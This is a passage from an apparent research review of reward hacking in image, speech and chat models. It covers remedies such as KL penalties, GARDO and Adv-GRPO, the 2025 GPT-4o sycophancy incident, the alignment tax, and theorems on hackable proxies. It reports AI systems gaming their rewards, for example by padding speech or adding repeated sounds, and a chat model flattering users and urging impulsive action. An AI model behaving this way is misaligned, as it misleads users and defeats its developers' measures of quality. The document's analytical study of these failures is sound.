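Between 1,000 and 10,000, the scores hardly change. At 500, all three are lower, including PickScore, which was trained on the same collection of choices. The weaker penalty therefore lowered both prompt alignment and the preference score, rather than trading one for the other.

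The FID figures measure how far the pictures moved, but not whether people would find them worse. Manujith and colleagues describe the three models as severely, moderately and mildly reward-hacked, and their sample pictures support this for the weaker penalties. The 750 model is less clear, because much of its FID of 50.04 may not be damage. With only 1,000 pictures in each set, FID is well above zero even when both sets come from the same model.

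DeRaDiff itself is a way to change the strength after training. At each denoising step, the program runs both the original and the fine-tuned model and combines their predictions:

new mean = (1 − λ) · (original model's mean) + λ · (fine-tuned model's mean)

The result approximates a model trained with the penalty strength divided by λ, so a model trained at strength 500 can imitate one trained at 2,000 with λ set to 0.25. This lowered the 500 model's FID from 61.61 to 47.13. The FID fell from 72.98 to 50.71 for the 250 model, but only from 50.04 to 48.43 for the 750 model.

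This method is similar to the weight scaling that Clark and colleagues had used to move a model partway back to the original. It acts on the distance from the reference model and, like the penalty, reverses welcome and unwelcome changes together. Generation also takes two network calls per step instead of one. The method works less well in the other direction. When Manujith and colleagues used the 2,000 model to imitate the 500 model, which requires a λ of 4, the PickScore was 0.2243, compared with 0.2273 for the actual 500 model.

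### Penalising only suspicious pictures

He and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. If a picture scores highly and deserves to, holding the model back just wastes training. Their method, GARDO, looks for pictures whose reward is suspiciously high compared with two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. It uses win rates, so that scores on different scales become comparable:

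U(x) = w(training reward of x) − average of w(other scores of x)

where w is the share of the pictures in the batch that x beats on a given score. Suppose one picture beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 10% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty U is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Another picture with the same text accuracy beats 80% and 70% on the other scores, so its uncertainty is 0.15. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty and leaves the rest unpenalised.

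Late in training, once every picture in a batch has perfect text, they all get the same reward, so the formula's first term is zero for all of them. The gate then selects the pictures that the other two scorers rank lowest. That may still be useful, but it no longer detects disagreement between those scorers and the reward.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at most. This lets the model keep improving, but it weakens the protection, because the penalty then limits how quickly the model moves away from the original and not how far it eventually goes. In the idealised case where every picture is penalised and training reaches the optimum before each replacement, each replacement multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/b). After n replacements, the result is the same model that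 a single run with a penalty of b/n would produce.

The third part of GARDO acts on the update instead of the distance from the reference. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad picture isn't rewarded for being unusual. The GARDO paper describes this as amplifying the reward of diverse pictures. But these distances tend to be well below 1, so the formula as printed will usually shrink positive advantages, most of all those of near-duplicates.

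The next table shows the results of training for legible text. Diversity is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
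| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 600 | 0.91 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 5.02 | 0.87 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 600 steps, GARDO learned text almost as quickly as GRPO without a penalty and kept the other scores near the original model's. The ordinary penalty did slightly better on PickScore and HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, but learned text more slowly. That run also omitted the division by the group's standard deviation, which He and colleagues found reduces the damage slightly even without a penalty. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, GARDO's text accuracy kept rising while its other scores fell, as one would expect if each renewal of the reference model weakens the protection.

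The pattern on GenEval was similar. After 2,000 steps, GARDO and GRPO without a penalty both scored 0.95, while GRPO with the ordinary penalty scored 0.81. GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.27, better than the 6.73 for GRPO without a penalty but worse than the original model's 9.70 and the 10.17 for GRPO with the penalty. In the counting experiment, GARDO matched the unpenalised model's accuracy on one to nine objects and drew ten correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the unpenalised model.

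### Checking one imperfect scorer with two others

He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among their "unseen" metrics. The generator was not trained to raise either score, but training used both to decide which pictures to penalise, so they are not fully held out. The diversity score has the same problem, because it relies on the DINOv3 features that training used to favour diverse pictures. PickScore, HPSv3 and CLIPScore are better evidence, and on the text task they support the claim that GARDO avoids most of the damage.

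The gate can catch a fault only if the two scorers rank the faulty picture low. In Hong and colleagues' test with malformed objects, the aesthetic score was higher for the malformed picture than for the sound one more often than the reverse, and ImageReward also sometimes scored the malformed picture higher. A sign with perfect letters above a distorted bicycle could easily pass. The gate may also penalize a plain black-and-white sign that is exactly what the user asked for, because it scores poorly for beauty.

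Shared preferences are a greater concern when the training reward is a preference model. If HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all favoured glossy pictures, a glossy picture would have a high win rate on all three and low uncertainty. He et al. trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and report better held-out scores with GARDO than with penalised Flow-GRPO, which added unnecessary detail to its pictures. But the held-out scores were also automatic, so they could share HPSv2's preferences.

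The model learned to render text much more slowly when He and colleagues added the two scorers to the reward, a simpler approach than using them as a gate. They gave text a weight of 0.8 and each scorer 0.1. They also applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that works differently from GRPO. GenEval reached 0.95 in 400 steps and HPSv3 rose to 12.17, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57. How well GARDO preserves diversity therefore depends on the algorithm it is added to.

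### Repairing the limit on each update

GRPO clips its updates, as DDPO does. A step that led to an above-average picture stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, where ε is a small constant.

Clipping works less well than it appears to in a flow model. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and an update moves the centre of that distribution. If the centre moves by k standard deviations, then over the pictures drawn from the old model, the logarithm of the ratio has

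mean = −k²/2 and standard deviation = k

The ratios therefore tend to fall below 1, more so as the update grows. About 31% of them are above 1 at k = 1, but only about 2% at k = 4. For large updates, the limit at 1 + ε therefore rarely applies, and training can keep reinforcing above-average pictures. The noise level also differs between denoising steps, so the same change to the model gives a different k at each step, and a single ε is strict at some steps and loose at others.

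Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, correct the clipping to reduce what they call implicit over-optimisation. This changes the update but not the reward or the reference model. They compare their method with Flow-GRPO by tracking the proxy score and a "gold" score, a second measure that stands for true quality. As Flow-GRPO's proxy score rose, its gold score soon began to fall continuously, and its pictures lost diversity, detail, visual quality and prompt alignment. With GRPO-Guard, the gold score stayed stable at a comparable proxy score.

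Since the proxy scores were comparable, slower training alone cannot explain the difference, and some of the damage blamed on rewards probably comes from poorly controlled updates. But better clipping does not change which images a reward scores highly. If HPS gives glossy pictures higher scores, well-limited updates will still make the pictures glossier.

### Training the reward against better pictures

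In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality pictures, so they change the reward by training the reward model on examples of good pictures. Another model, Qwen-Image, generates eight of these reference pictures for each prompt.

With PickScore as the reward, the method, Adv-GRPO, works as follows.

1. The program trains the generator with GRPO and compares its average reward with that of the reference pictures.
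2. If the generator's pictures score higher on average, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking.
3. It then trains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the reference pictures high and the generator's pictures low.
4. Training of the generator continues with the updated reward.

If oversaturated colours had been earning extra reward, step 3 should remove the advantage, provided that the reference pictures aren't oversaturated as well.

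A text reader has no slope to train in this way, so for legible text Mao and colleagues leave it unchanged and add a second reward:

R = λ · (text accuracy) + (1 − λ) · (CLIP similarity to a reference picture)

An image with perfect letters but a blurred street behind them no longer gets the maximum reward, because it looks less like the reference image. This reward is combined rather than adversarial, and it can only discourage faults that affect CLIP's embedding of the image.

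Applied to Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO had almost the same task scores as Flow-GRPO: 22.78 against 22.82 on PickScore, and 0.91 for both on text accuracy. Twelve expert raters then compared pictures from different methods in pairs, on 100 prompts per setting, for 12,000 judgements in total. With the PickScore reward, Adv-GRPO won 70.0% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO on image quality. With the text reward, it won 85.3% on aesthetics. Even if the twelve judgements on each prompt counted as only one, 70% of 100 prompts would be about four standard errors from an even split.

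This is stronger evidence than another automatic score, but it doesn't show the damage is gone. Against the original model, Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics with the PickScore reward and 77.6% on prompt alignment with the text reward. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality and training for text still slightly reduced aesthetics.

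Mao and colleagues also tested Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and found it much weaker, with a PickScore of 21.84 and a text accuracy of 0.80. Liu and colleagues had reached a text accuracy of 0.92 with a penalty, on a related model. Mao and colleagues' run may have had too strong a penalty or too little training, so a well-tuned penalty would probably do better.

Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with a reward built on DINOv2, an earlier version of the same vision network. They froze the network and trained a small classifier on its features to tell reference pictures from generated ones. The classifier uses both the whole picture and randomly chosen patches, so it can respond to faults in the background. Raters preferred the resulting pictures to the original model's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and prompt alignment and image quality also improved. But text accuracy rose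 only from 0.59 to 0.69, far less than with a reward that reads the text.

Some of these gains could come from Qwen-Image, since the generator was learning from that model's pictures. But raters preferred the adversarial DINOv2 version to one simply fine-tuned on the reference pictures in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality. The reference pictures do strongly influence what the generator learns. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures, the generator learned to draw in an anime style.

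## The same effect in speech and chat models

Developers of speech synthesisers use a reward much like the one for legible signs, with a speech recogniser in place of the text reader. The model speaks a sentence, the recogniser transcribes it, and the reward rises as the transcript gets closer to the sentence. A perfectly transcribed recording gets almost the same reward whether the voice is lively or flat.

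### Clearer words in a flatter voice

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean voice this way. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech. They started from Llasa-1B, an open model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens, and adapted it to Korean and then to 18 hours of one woman's customer-service calls. They then applied GRPO with a reward built from two measures. The character error rate (CER) measures mistakes in the transcript as the reward for legible signs measures misspellings. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when the recogniser gives the correct text a high probability. The reward combines them as

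R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_n), with U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c · CER) and U_n = exp(−NLL/τ_n)

where τ_c and τ_n set how sensitive the reward is to each measure. Suppose the recogniser transcribes two recordings perfectly, so U_c is 1 for both, but is more confident about one (U_n = 0.9) than the other (U_n = 0.8). Their rewards are 0.957 and 0.909. If the less confident result comes from a livelier delivery, training penalises the liveliness even though every word is correct.

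Shin and colleagues tested the models on 50 call-centre sentences. In 596 blind comparisons, 27 listeners chose the recording with the more natural pitch and flow. The votes produced Elo ratings, in which a higher number means a model won more often or against stronger rivals.

| Model | CER (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward fine-tuning | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO, transcription reward | 2.20 | 754 |
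| GRPO, transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63 | 879 |
| Preference training, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| Preference training, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| Preference training, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

The model fine-tuned on the transcription reward had the lowest error rate but also the lowest listener rating, below the three commercial systems in the test. It rated 396 points below the original model, which on the standard Elo scale means that listeners would prefer the original about 91% of the time. The fine-tuned model's pitch also varied less, which supports the listeners' judgement. This is collateral degradation, because the words became easier to recognise while the delivery got worse. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the loss in delivery, because the recogniser Whisper supplied both the error rates and at least part of the reward.

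Adding a reward for similarity to the target speaker's voice didn't help. The model often spoke the whole sentence and then failed to stop, and the extra sounds counted as errors. The reward still included character error rate (CER), so the property that degraded was a rewarded one. Shin and colleagues describe this as unstable training and partial reward hacking.

Shin and colleagues' remedy was direct preference optimisation. In each of three rounds, people chose the better recording in each of 200 pairs, and the model trained on those choices while staying close to its previous version. They conclude that this restores natural prosody. But the preference training started from the original model, not the flattened one, so it avoided the damage rather than repairing it. Only the model from round 2 beat the original, by 40 points, and they report no confidence intervals.

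### The same reward with better results

A transcription reward doesn't always flatten speech. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), who are not the Flow-GRPO team, used the same formula and weights on another open model, CosyVoice2, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*. In each of four languages, ten native speakers rated the naturalness of 30 samples on a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings rose significantly in all four languages, for example from 4.22 to 4.43 in English. In Korean, the error rate fell from 8.58% to 6.16%.

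They also trained Llasa-1B, the model Shin and colleagues had adapted. Its error rate in Chinese fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, measured with a recogniser that wasn't used for the reward. Naturalness didn't improve significantly, but they don't report a decline.

Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 sentences with a KL penalty of 0.1, while Shin and colleagues used 1.6 million text prompts and report no penalty for their GRPO runs. CosyVoice2 also leaves acoustic detail to a separate module, which stayed frozen. Shin and colleagues asked listeners specifically about pitch and flow, whereas the other listeners judged overall naturalness.

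The starting error rate may matter too. If many recordings contain mispronounced or missing words, the accurate ones probably also sound more natural, so naturalness covaries positively with the reward. Once errors are rare, most of the remaining difference in reward comes from the recogniser's confidence, which may favour an even delivery. Liu and colleagues found that most recordings they analysed already had the maximum CER reward, so their rewards differed only in NLL. Nobody has tested whether this shift from errors to confidence causes the flat voice.

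### Rewarding words and delivery separately

*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because one model was trained with each reward alone and with both. The model has to speak a given line in character, using a description of the scene and the speaker. The training data came from Chinese television drama.

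To score style, they use a separate audio language model. It receives the transcript, the generated recording and the transcript again, and then computes the probability of the original actor's recording as a continuation:

MCLP = (1/n) · Σ_k log P(actor's token k | transcript, generated speech, transcript, actor's earlier tokens)

where n is the number of audio tokens in the actor's recording. A matching delivery makes the actor's recording more probable and the score higher. The combined reward is

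R = MCLP + 15 − 10 · CER if CER is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off prevents the model from earning a reward for expressive gibberish. The next table gives average ratings from 48 trained annotators, on a scale from 0.5 to 5, of how well the delivery suited the scene and character. All the GRPO models were trained with a very weak KL penalty of 0.001.

| Training | CER (%) | MCLP | Style rating |
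|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 3.33 | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Then transcription reward only | 0.78 | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| Then style reward only | 61.14 | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Then both rewards | 1.13 | −4.636 | 3.58 |

Training with the transcription reward alone made the words more accurate but the speech flatter, as Shin and colleagues had found in Korean. With the style reward alone, the model hacked the reward by adding repetitive sounds to the ends of its lines, which earned the highest MCLP but the lowest style rating. Word accuracy, which this reward didn't measure, also fell.

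Combining the rewards improved both word accuracy and style over supervised training. The weight on CER probably contributed to this. One wrong character in twenty lowers the reward by 0.5 points, while an MCLP advantage of just over 0.1 predicted the listeners' preference over 80% of the time. Trading word accuracy for style would therefore rarely have raised the total reward, and the style reward could still distinguish between recordings with equally accurate words.

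### Speech-quality scores as rewards

General speech-quality scores are meant to predict how listeners would rate a recording, so they might offer a simpler way to protect the delivery. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Qwen3-TTS family on several such scores, one at a time and without a KL penalty. They judged the results with UTMOS, an automatic score that none of the runs used as a reward, and with 300 comparisons by 30 listeners.

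| Reward | UTMOS | Listener Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.51 | 2098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 ± 115 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 ± 109 |
| DNSMOS | 4.41 | 2010 ± 98 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 ± 94 |
| Word error rate, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2 | 4.56 | 2125 ± 95 |

Training on SCOREQ raised that score almost to its maximum while the recordings degenerated into padding. Adding a KL penalty of 0.1 didn't prevent this, and UTMOS still fell to 1.23. The penalty had worked well for legible signs, where a blurred background earned no extra reward. Here the padding earned a much higher reward, which could outweigh the penalty.

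On recordings from older systems with audible defects, the kind of speech it was built for, SCOREQ matched listeners' preferences on about 91% of pairs. On recordings from four clean commercial systems, it matched them on about 50%, no better than chance. Those clean recordings are hard for people to judge too, since individual listeners agreed with a clear majority only 76% of the time. A modern speech model starts out in the range where SCOREQ predicts preference poorly, and training can then move the model towards sounds that SCOREQ rates incorrectly.

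The combined reward avoided the collapse, and its word error rate term discourages padding and missing words. But the models trained on the combined reward and on Distill-MOS alone both have Elo scores statistically tied with the original model's. The experiment supports the combination more as a safeguard than as a way to improve speech.

Other developers have added rewards for delivery. *EmphTTS* (2026) builds on the finding that transcription rewards make speech monotonous by adding a reward for emphasis. *HPRO* (2026) separates the speech tokens into content and style to address the opposite problem, in which a reward for emotion makes the words unintelligible.

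*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system whose language-model reward covers content, duration, diversity and prosody. The diversity term is meant to discourage mechanical delivery. The developers also left prompts with style instructions or dialects out of the first phase of reward training, because that phase's reward didn't measure them. The system ranked first, within a statistical tie, on a public listening leaderboard in July 2026, but the ranking doesn't show how much the extra reward terms contributed.

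### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about the training. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that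 user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The covariance identity for a weighted sum of rewards shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. In an invented example, candour has a covariance of +0.03 with the primary reward and −0.05 with the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the combined covariance is 0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.05 = +0.014, and candour initially rises with training. At 50%, it is −0.010, and candour falls. OpenAI has the data but hasn't published the real weights or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, so its explanation, which it calls an early assessment, remains only plausible.

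Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality showed no general problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update.

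The user trial was a poor check on the new reward. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the same bias raises both the training reward and the trial result. PickScore similarly failed to detect the loss of prompt alignment in FLUX.1-dev.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to treating problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, and to adding sycophancy evaluations.

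Some of the best-known explanations came from outside OpenAI. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to commentators who suspected a change in the system prompt. The prompt clearly had some influence, since OpenAI used it to reduce the flattery, but the company blames the training in its detailed account. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI had ignored its expert testers. OpenAI says it considered their concerns and overruled them, which it now calls the wrong decision.

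Outsiders have also interpreted sycophancy as reward hacking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups it with wordiness and high-contrast image artefacts as surface traits that a simplified reward favours. The label fits GPT-4o if the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were meant to measure how useful its answers were. If they were meant to measure immediate user satisfaction, the update may have achieved its aim, and the loss of candour was collateral degradation.

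### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the general ability a language model loses when it is trained to suit human preferences or to be safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the classic example with a reward. OpenAI trained GPT-3 against a reward model based on human preferences, and performance fell on some standard language tasks. To limit the loss, its researchers mixed text from the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The objective then has the form

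(mean reward) − b · KL + g · (mean log-probability of pretraining text)

where g is the weight of the added term. The KL penalty compares the models only on the prompts used for reward training. The pretraining term also gives the model a reason to stay good at other text, so it addresses the spillover between prompts that the covariance identity leaves out.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that training on human preferences also reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tested, model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best, though the survey notes that a slight loss remained. Clark and colleagues' weight scaling for image generators works on a similar principle.

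Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a much larger loss from purely supervised training, without any reward. They trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions and model answers. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length before refusing.

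The next table shows accuracy on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. All three models have 32 billion parameters and started from the same base model.

| Model | Measure | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | GPQA accuracy | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| s1.1 | Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
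| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | GPQA accuracy | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | GPQA accuracy | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
| LIMO | Harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

The s1.1 tests also included two sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy over all three benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The DirectRefusal average was lower than the 40.8% the base model scored before it was trained to reason. One of the mathematics sets, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so its results are imprecise, but accuracy fell sharply with DirectRefusal on all three benchmarks.

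Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for them one after the other. The LIMO results don't fit this well, because SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by eight points without making it safer. Refusing a harmful question also doesn't logically require worse answers to a harmless mathematics problem.

The cause could be the training format rather than the safety content. DirectRefusal may teach a model to cut its reasoning short, even where long reasoning would help. Fine-tuning the same models on harmless questions with equally short chains of thought would be a good test. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites some evidence against this idea, a later study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the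 source of the training answers may also matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill lost only one point with SafeChain, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled its own output.

The results in Safety Tax contradict SafeChain's report that its data could improve both safety and some reasoning scores. Safety Tax also warns that its findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. It therefore shows that training for one quality can damage another without a reward, but it cannot show how much of the damage in reward fine-tuning comes from the reward.

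*SAVeR²* (2026) first uses examples to teach a reasoning model to think about safety. It then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and trains the model with several automatically checkable rewards, aiming to improve safety without losing general ability. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. This definition leaves open whether a tax is inevitable, since performance could hold or improve. It also counts any drop caused by further training as a tax, even if training on harmless data would have caused the same drop.

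Recent work has mostly accepted that the tax exists and tried to reduce it. During safety training, one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Reasoning training can also weaken safety. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers rose from 16.7% in the base model to 60.4% in s1.1 after reasoning training, much as fine-tuning on harmless Pokémon pictures weakened the safety tuning of Stable Diffusion.

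### What prompt alignment means outside images

In ordinary speech synthesis, the prompt is the sentence to speak, so transcription accuracy measures prompt alignment. Shin and colleagues' reward improved prompt alignment but damaged voice quality. HPS had the opposite effect on images, making them glossier but less faithful to their prompts. The closest match among the image cases is the one involving legible signs.

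In role-play speech, the prompt describes the scene and the character as well as the words to say, so a flat reading with every word correct follows only part of the prompt. A flatter voice can therefore count as a loss of quality in one task and a loss of prompt alignment in another, depending on what the user specified.

A chat model shows prompt alignment when it follows instructions and answers the question. A sycophantic model can still do both. If a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, enthusiastic praise answers the request but misleads the user. The response loses accuracy and candour, which can require the model to contradict the prompt. Image generators rarely need to do this, because a user who asks for a purple elephant usually wants a picture of one.

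The alignment tax is closer to the image cases in which training on one kind of prompt worsened results on another, such as when removing garbage trucks made a generator worse at other objects. It is often easier to measure than a loss of image quality, because a mathematics problem has a correct answer.

The comparison is also limited because an image generator fills a canvas of fixed size, while a speech or chat model determines when its output ends. This allows failures such as endless sound, padding and repeated noises at the end of a line. A conversation can also continue for weeks, and a user may welcome each flattering reply and still end up worse off. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account that the update did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

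## What theory says about optimising part of what matters

In most of these cases, the reward measured only part of what people wanted. Several theorems describe what happens when someone optimises such a reward hard enough, but their assumptions fit some of the cases much better than others.

### Attributes that compete for a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but each one uses up part of a limited resource. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

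The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource. Using that to increase a rewarded attribute would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

The person might still be better off overall. But by the second theorem, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes their utility below any chosen level if a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when returns diminish, so that each further unit of a rewarded attribute adds less utility or uses more of the resource. Without diminishing returns there may be no loss. For example, if utility is the sum of the attributes and the resource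 limits that same sum, moving a unit from one attribute to another doesn't change utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. The proxy is revenue plus engagement, and the system raises these two equally while lowering the others equally. Utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1, the others at 0, and a utility of 14.1, lower than at the start.

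It is less clear what the shared resource would be in an image generator. File size fits best, because grass and fur take up bytes, and the compressibility reward can keep rising until both are gone. Probability is also limited, since the probabilities of all images for a prompt must add up to one. But attributes don't have to compete for it, because one image can have several. For example, a picture of three people in coats on a beach is both safe and faithful to its prompt.

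The KL penalty differs from the resource in the theorem, which an attribute uses up merely by staying high. The KL penalty penalises changes, so it often protects attributes that the reward omits. The invented beach example is an exception because keeping the people while removing the swimwear required a larger change than emptying the beach.

Network capacity could also be the limited resource, since a finite set of weights can't do everything perfectly. But the theorem forces a trade-off only once the resource runs out, and several models seem to have been far from that limit. SAGE recovered most of the lost prompt alignment at almost the same level of safety, and Hong and colleagues found that all four reward settings improved the smaller Janus-Pro on every WISE measure.

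Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a rough attempt at this. The second is to update the proxy regularly, rewarding whichever attributes currently matter most. Adv-GRPO does something similar when it retrains PickScore during training.

The guarantee for updating the proxy assumes an efficient optimiser, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps a rewarded one. Without this assumption, a tiny gain in the proxy could come with a huge loss in the omitted attributes, and the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. Neural network training doesn't meet the assumption, because an update can damage an ability without increasing the reward.

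### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, don't assume a limited resource. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two possible models, P and Q, such that

proxy(P) < proxy(Q) but true(P) > true(Q)

where each value is the model's average reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. A proxy that gives every model the same average is unhackable but useless.

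Even a proxy that ranks every image correctly can be hackable. Suppose a generator can draw a poor, a fair or a good image, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Model P always draws the fair image, so it averages 1 on both rewards. Model Q draws the good image 40% of the time and the poor one 60% of the time, so it averages a higher proxy reward than P (1.2) but a lower true reward (0.8).

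The proof that such pairs are almost unavoidable uses the same kind of mixture. Any model has the same true reward as some mixture of the best and worst models, and the same proxy reward as a possibly different mixture of the two. For P, the share of good images is 50% in the first mixture and 33% in the second. Any mixture between these, such as Q, has a higher proxy reward than P and a lower true reward. The two rewards are unhackable only if they give the same share for every model, which means that they rank all models identically. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to any set of models whose probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. Such pairs remain almost unavoidable even among nearly optimal models.

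The result is less pessimistic if there are only finitely many models. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this proxy is unhackable, because any increase in the proxy score adds at least 1 in true value and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the other two rooms is worth more than cleaning the attic but scores 0. If the robot can act at random, the first proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic half the time scores 0.5 on that proxy, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth twice as much.

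Skalse and colleagues also claimed that a finite set containing at least two models that behave differently always allows a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the points representing the models' behaviour not all lie on one line. With only two models, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order.

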